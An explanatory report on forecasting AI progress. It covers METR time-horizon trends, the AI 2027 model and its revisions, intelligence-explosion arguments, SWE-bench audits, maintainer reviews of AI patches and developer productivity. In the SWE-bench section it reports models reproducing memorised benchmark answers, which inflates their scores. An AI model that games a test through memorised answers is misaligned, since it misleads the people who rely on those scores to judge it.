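METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

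A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the two recent estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days (since 2023) and 89 days (since 2024). The new tasks therefore give no sign of a slowdown and no clear sign of further acceleration. They also revealed no ceiling, though they are much longer and could easily have exposed one that the old suite was too short to show.

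The result also fits badly with the original seven-month trend. In early 2026 Cotra calculated that this trend would give a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast in January was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. A working week is about twice what the trend implied, but well short of her revised guess.

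The new suite addresses some of the old suite's weaknesses better than others, the most urgent being the shortage of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as far longer, by METR's estimate, than those in the original suite. The longer tasks should narrow the intervals around horizon estimates. An interval proportionally as wide as that for Opus 4.6 would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 18 and 220 hours.

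Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks, because timing several experts on a task of a week or more is slow and expensive. Kinniment and colleagues devote one appendix to estimating difficulty and timing people, and another to diagnostics for the horizon. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended that readers interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks.

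The human testers' unfamiliarity with the code may matter a little less on longer tasks. A day spent learning the code takes up all of a one-day task but only a fifth of a five-day one. An employee who has worked on the code for years still has an advantage that the test does not measure.

METR broadened the suite by adding more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. This makes the suite more representative of research work, but it also changes the mix of tasks again, as Time Horizon 1.1 did. Part of any difference between the old and new doubling times may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

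### Why a 40-hour horizon is not a week of work

Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon takes over from a developer at an insurance company for a week. The horizon means that the agent would have about an even chance of finishing one self-contained software task that would take a capable freelancer 40 hours. The developer, who knows the code, might need only two days for the same task.

The developer spends much of the week on work unlike these tasks. For example, a colleague reports that some customers are getting the wrong premium, and the developer remembers that the pricing rules changed in the spring. Or two departments want conflicting features, and somebody has to find out which one matters more. METR deliberately leaves this kind of work out of its tasks so that people and agents start with the same information. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work. It has also found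 that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic score.

The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work METR tests, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete week-long programming tasks might be limited to tasks of a few minutes in another field.

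A measured horizon can also understate what agents can do. When the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Cotra points out that such projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but she thinks agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on work like this, where the goals are extremely well specified.

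Cotra doubts that human hours remain a sensible measure of difficulty for much longer projects. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But in a month-long software project, one person can build an online shop's checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and the project may even go better if somebody writes down how the pieces fit together. If every long project could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

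Cotra thinks dividing a project into separate tasks probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways a task list can't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. That work is much like the work between tasks that Narayanan expects people to keep doing. But Cotra also expects the approach to succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and can document far more than a human team would have the patience to.

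One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it, instead of one person. A project that would take one programmer a year but a team only a month would then count as a one-month task, while a mathematical problem that takes a year however many people work on it would still count as a one-year task.

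## How do forecasters get from time horizons to automated research?

An agent with a 40-hour horizon on coding tasks is far from doing the work of a research lab. Trend forecasters connect the two in four steps. First, the horizon keeps growing at roughly its recent pace. Second, it reaches a length at which an agent that completes tasks that long can do all the coding at an AI company, which makes it an automated coder. Third, automated coding speeds up AI research. Fourth, faster research brings forward AI that can also decide what to research.

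Someone can think research is much harder to automate than coding and still expect automated research to follow soon after automated coding. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects, restating the case in *AI 2027*, supposes that people without AI help would need perhaps five years to get from automated coders to automated researchers. If automated coders made progress five times as fast, that step would take one year.

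Critics say the forecasters rely too much on straight lines. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that a straight line is "a great place for a forecast to start".

### From a working week to a working year

Suppose an automated coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it has to grow by a factor of 50, which is about 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 40 months at the original doubling time of seven months.

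The date moves if the coder needs ten working years instead of one, or if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Required horizon | First doubling takes | Date if doublings stay the same length | Date if each is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 7 months | March 2030 | July 2029 |
| 20,000 hours | 3.6 months | July 2029 | September 2028 |
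| 20,000 hours | 7 months | February 2032 | June 2030 |

At the recent pace, requiring a time horizon ten times longer delays the automated coder by only a year. Requiring higher reliability seems to add even less delay. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) note in *Timelines Forecast* that METR's horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long as those for 50%, and a fivefold increase takes about eight months. Doubts about the exact number of hours therefore don't trouble the forecasters much, because even large errors cause fairly short delays as long as growth stays exponential.

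But eight months may not be enough for reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon for 90% success at hours or days rather than months, even on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

The calculation also assumes that agents can automate research once their time horizon is long enough, but agents may keep doubling their horizon on clearly specified tasks without ever learning to work out what their colleagues need.

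### How the *AI 2027* model worked

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model behind *AI 2027* to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

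Their simpler method extended METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% success, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic put the required horizon at six weeks and Lifland put it at ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best people, but he set the figure for METR's tasks much higher because those tasks leave out some of what makes real work hard. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. At 4.5 months per doubling, the trend would take more than five years to get from one end of that interval to the other.

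Lifland put more weight on a second method, which estimates the differences between benchmark tasks and real work one by one. It starts when agents match the best humans on five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. The forecasters then guessed how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each remaining gap would take. These are the median guesses of Lifland and of two professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch:

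| What the agent still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work with a vague description and no tests supplied | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

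Lifland's median guesses add up to three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. The model drew each gap at random from a wide range rather than adding these medians, and it shortened the total because better AI would speed up research along the way.

Narayanan's objection concerns the third row, where agents no longer have tests and clear instructions. Lifland's interval for this gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months. He guessed how much agents lose without intermediate feedback, how far working without that feedback is from work that is truly hard to judge, and how much of the gap earlier progress would have closed. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine these guesses. He also wrote that benchmark progress had repeatedly led him to expect more real-world impact than he saw, and that he might be underestimating "work that is hard to even describe as 'tasks'".

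FutureSearch had a more concrete reason for its longer estimate. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score about 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the agent, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. An agent that progresses by trying many small changes and keeping those that score well does much worse on tasks without a score.

The second method is a serious answer to the complaint that benchmarks are not real work, because its forecast includes an estimate of the gaps between the two. But the estimate for the gap that matters most in this dispute is mostly intuition, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the same is true of the forecast as a whole.

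In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. The overall medians, which also allowed for wars, regulation and other outside events, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. *AI 2027* depicted a year its authors considered among the most likely, but their overall medians were later.

### A curve that reaches infinity

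The model's most criticised assumption was that horizon growth might be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, not counting any speed-up from AI doing research. One reason was that doublings had recently become faster. Another was that a person who can handle a one-month project needs to learn little more to handle a two-month one, but has more to learn when going from one-day projects to two-day ones.

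Critics objected to what this assumption does to the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Counting from March 2025, the curve's horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however long a horizon the coder needs. The curve's forecast also barely depends on how good AI is today. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 73 months with steady doublings and 37 on the curve. If AI could manage only one-second tasks at the start, steady doublings would take 44 months longer, but the curve only five.

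Lifland partly agreed. In May 2025 he replaced the fixed probability of superexponential growth with one that starts lower and rises as horizons grow, which moved the first method's median back by five months. He also replied that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed on its own, because the case for superexponential growth is weaker when AI can do only very short tasks. His reply answers the one-second example, but the probability at longer horizons is still a matter of judgment.

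An infinite horizon is also less absurd than it sounds, because if an AI were as good as skilled people at tasks of every length, there might be no length at which its success rate fell to half. The curve therefore has to bend upwards at some point if AI ever fully matches people. Forecasters disagree about when that would happen, and a constant 10% is a guess.

The data so far don't settle whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. On Lifland's curve, the doublings between March 2025 and November 2026 would have averaged 3.6 months, the same as the recent estimate, and the next one would take about 2.5 months. The difference should show within a year. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach about 400 hours by November 2027 with steady 3.6-month doublings, or about 3,000 hours on Lifland's curve.

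The forecasters also corrected parts of the model unrelated to the curve. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research added 13 months to the first method's median and eight to the second's. In all, the May revision moved the medians to February 2029 and March 2030. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, progress at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast as normal, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

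The AI Futures Project replaced the model that month, but the new one was just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the new model has 33 parameters, and that changing only the one controlling superexponential growth could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model METR proposes has eight parameters.

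### Does faster coding mean faster research?

Researchers at an AI company have to run experiments as well as write code. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in a minute instead of a day, but the experiment occupies a thousand chips for a week, the researcher still waits a week for the result. Agents can save some of that time by catching bugs before the run, making the code more efficient or finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question. To speed up research further, the company needs more chips or better judgment about which experiments to run, which AI researchers call research taste.

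Lifland and Jurkovic built this limit into their model. They guessed that agents able to match the best humans on RE-Bench might make researchers 50% more productive, but that algorithms would improve only 15% faster because computing power is limited. They attributed about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so AI as a whole would improve about 7% faster.

They expected the superhuman coder to speed up progress much more, though far less than it would speed up coding. Thirty times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast, can do 900 times as much coding. Lifland estimated that this would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. If computing power kept growing as before, Lifland's figure implies that AI overall would improve almost five times as fast, which would shorten the time between coder and researcher from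 five years to about one.

Whether 8.5 is right depends partly on an assumption outside the definition. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. If its taste were much worse, it could use up the chips on badly chosen experiments, and the five years would shrink much less.

Economists describe the feedback from better AI to faster research with an equation. *AI 2027*'s critics and defenders can both use it, because its result depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a standard version, for a lab with a fixed stock of chips and AI that does research as well as people:

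dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

A is how efficiently the AI uses computing power, so doubling A is like doubling the number of researchers. The constant k sets the overall speed. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ equals β, A doubles at regular intervals. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last.

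With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% more time, so the acceleration does not last. In a July 2026 note on a related economic model, researchers at METR (2026) call the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might end, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

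Even when λ is larger, the equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. A lab has to train the improved AI before that AI can help design the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If every round takes four months, a lab gets three rounds a year, and the year's progress depends on how much each round improves the AI.

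### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project now uses two milestones that are easier to picture than the superhuman coder. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

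In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The August update also added training time to the forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

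In the same update they admitted "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. They could not say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo thought engineers were working twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. Measured as a gain over normal speed, that is a rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

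This method doesn't require deciding what a horizon means, but it depends on a starting speed-up that is hard to measure. Kokotajlo had a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of four times. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 instead of four moves the forecast from September 2027 to May 2029.

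The forecasts changed much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

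| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much benchmark gains speed up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |

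The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods overlap. METR's report on a single company influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence, and several of the trends rely on that company's data or on what staff say about their own productivity. February 2027 is the weakest date because it comes from rare runs of a model whose predictions had just differed from the actual results, and they could not determine what was wrong with the model. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

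These forecasts no longer depend much on the time horizon. If the required horizon is 2,000 hours, the steady trend would produce an automated coder in July 2028, which is later than the forecasters now expect an automated researcher. The forecasts are therefore less vulnerable to the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy, but more vulnerable to errors in measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research.

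### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), is the best-known recent case against a runaway acceleration. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simple illustration, suppose each improvement leads to another that is a fifth as large. The gains shrink toward zero, and the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original improvement.

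The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's case in four arguments: AI could automate only short stretches of research at OpenAI; each increase in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before; keeping up the pace requires exponentially more chips and money; and progress showed no sign of accelerating.

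METR's report on Anthropic, which came out less than six weeks later, weakened the last argument. The argument about cost has held up better. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Acceleration that depends on fast-growing company budgets can end when those budgets stop growing.

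In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel would dramatically increase AI's capabilities. In the economists' equation, this view amounts to a low value of λ.

The best reply to Naam is that an automated researcher doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Most of the November extrapolations put its arrival in 2027 or 2028 without any further acceleration from automation. His calculation applies to what happens after that, and even then the strength of the loop may change. While people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however good AI is at the rest. That limit disappears once AI does the last tenth too. A loop that looks weak during partial automation could therefore become much stronger as automation nears completion, although chips and experiments would still limit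 it.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can learn the last part of the work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks it can, because computers can check the results of AI research, as they can in mathematics. A lab can measure how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements made for one task can also help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for images. On this view, AI could remain worse than people at most jobs and still become good enough at AI research to fix its other weaknesses.

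Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that researchers first have to turn a vague goal into a measurement that an AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answers that good measurements already exist. He adds that better data explained more of the recent progress in pre-training than new model designs did, and that this data came mainly from filtering text and generating new text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields. His answer is convincing for pre-training, where prediction error has guided research for years. It is less convincing for the abilities that agents still lack, because a lab that wants to improve an agent's judgment first needs a reliable way to tell good judgment from bad.

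## Does passing a benchmark mean usable code and more software?

Researchers have found that the gains from AI-written code shrink as the code moves through a software project. Maintainers decide whether to merge a change, developers bundle merged changes into a release, and users decide whether to install it. Maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches from 2024 and 2025 that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Developers who use AI make nearly three times as many commits (saved sets of changes) but publish only about 30% more releases.

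### Faulty tests and remembered answers

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. These were tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. They demanded details that the task description did not mention, so they rejected correct solutions.
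- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the agent had not been asked to do.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagrams to use type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the request never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In a SymPy task with wide tests, the original developer had fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

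Faults like these lower scores, but contamination raises them. A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw the tasks or their solutions in training, which is hard to avoid when both are public. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a setting called edit_only that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

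OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorized. It found that all three had been trained on at least some of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct line numbers of a change.

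The audit also makes the later scores harder to interpret. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 95.5%, as Claude Mythos 5 did, fails only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must pass at least 59 of the faulty ones. It may remember the answers or know the projects' conventions well enough to guess what the tests require, neither of which has much to do with repairing software. This affects the most recent gains much more than the earlier ones, because a model can reach 80% without passing any of the 82.

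Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after an audit in which it judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks broken too. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

### What maintainers do with patches that pass

Even a sound test checks only what the program does, while maintainers also have to read the code and work with it for years. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

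The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches were human-written, although a maintainer might have recognised some. They accepted only 68% of these patches, which is low for code already in their own projects. But they rated the patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many rejections were probably matters of taste. METR therefore treated 68% as equivalent to a perfect score. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its work on 25%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 25/68, or 37%.

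On average, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, even though they passed the tests. Others broke something elsewhere in the project. The mildest complaint was poor quality, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Newer models tended to fail for milder reasons. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

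METR made the comparison easier for the agents by telling the maintainers not to require new tests, which projects normally expect. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could close much of the gap, and does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit.

Forecasters need to know whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but METR considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

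METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because SWE-bench has few long tasks. If the ratio between them stayed constant and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, using the maintainers' judgments would push a forecast back by about ten months. The delay would grow if the ratio increased, which METR's data are too noisy to rule out.

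### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar review of the latest models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For the first version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took over 40 hours to write, mostly because the developers had to specify what they would accept.

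The benchmark then applies those standards automatically:

- Tests check that the change works, and other programs check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code. A test that passes on the broken version has not captured the problem.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch agents that alter more than they need to.
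- A language model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

FrontierCode also uses a language model to adapt tests to the names an agent has chosen, which would keep the tests from rejecting a correct solution to the pylint task over its names. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches' scores depend on how many of the weighted criteria they meet.

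The grading can be strict. In one task, the agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. A human colleague would probably have received a short comment and fixed the problem in a minute.

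Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and requires larger changes. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both. Every model scored lower than on the previous version, including these five:

| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1 |
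|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison.

Patches that clear every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 49% means that at least 49% of patches, and probably more, cleared every blocker. It does not mean that maintainers would merge 49% of them. The benchmark also lacks a human comparison like METR's 68%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the merged change had overlooked. FrontierCode 2.0 may therefore hold agents to a higher standard than the projects held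 people to.

The results still suggest that the gap METR found has not closed. The best agents now pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but they lose about half the points when maintainers set the grading criteria and the request leaves some requirements unstated. Cognition reports that models still struggle to infer what users want and to anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, but METR's independent reviewers made similar complaints about earlier models.

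### Do developers get more done?

An agent whose patches need correcting can still save its user a lot of time, but in a randomised trial METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The result surprised METR and other experts, because the best models could by then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. METR now thinks the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work.

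The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about today's tools. METR's later study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered these estimates too low, partly because some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed cases where AI probably helped most.

The most detailed evidence from a single company points to a larger gain. In June 2025, a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of those pull requests to AI.

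AI may not account for all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. But the firm did not choose at random who used AI or how much, and more productive developers may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

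The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't appear to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, which would be the easiest way to cheat. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase therefore looks like real work, although none of these checks measures whether the work was worth doing.

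Quality did not drop suddenly either. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier merged change stayed flat or fell slightly. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, but bugs in AI-written code may not be the cause, because developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Still, He and colleagues cannot rule out slower damage, because reverts don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that works now but will be hard to change later.

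Much of the strain fell on the people who check the code. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The firm coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

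Acceptance therefore means less than it used to. The firm still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, but people examined far fewer of them. The change is similar but milder in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very prolific accounts.

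Conditions at the firm were nearly ideal for AI, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Most projects in METR's slowdown trial were also mature, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

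### From more code to more software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. To see how much of this work reaches users, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

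They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that take on a task and return with a pull request. With the effects of all three added together, the gains look like this:

| Measure | With AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
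| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain in code output does not carry through to releases. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is better evidence of this than lines of code, which are a poor measure of work because AI can produce a great many of them with almost no effort.

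These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Total code therefore grew by a smaller percentage than these averages.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. If busy periods explain that rise, they could explain only a small part of the 109% rise in commits from agents that work alongside developers. The same agents raised releases by only 20%, so a bias of that size would be a much bigger problem for the estimate of releases.

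A count of releases can also miss real progress, because a team that still publishes once a month may be putting twice as much into each release. To measure more directly what users receive, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores. But use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users.

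Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people have not found them yet. Demand for apps is also limited, however good they are. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be. For example, if an accountant uses an agent to build a tool for her own office, she doesn't publish it and it gets no downloads.

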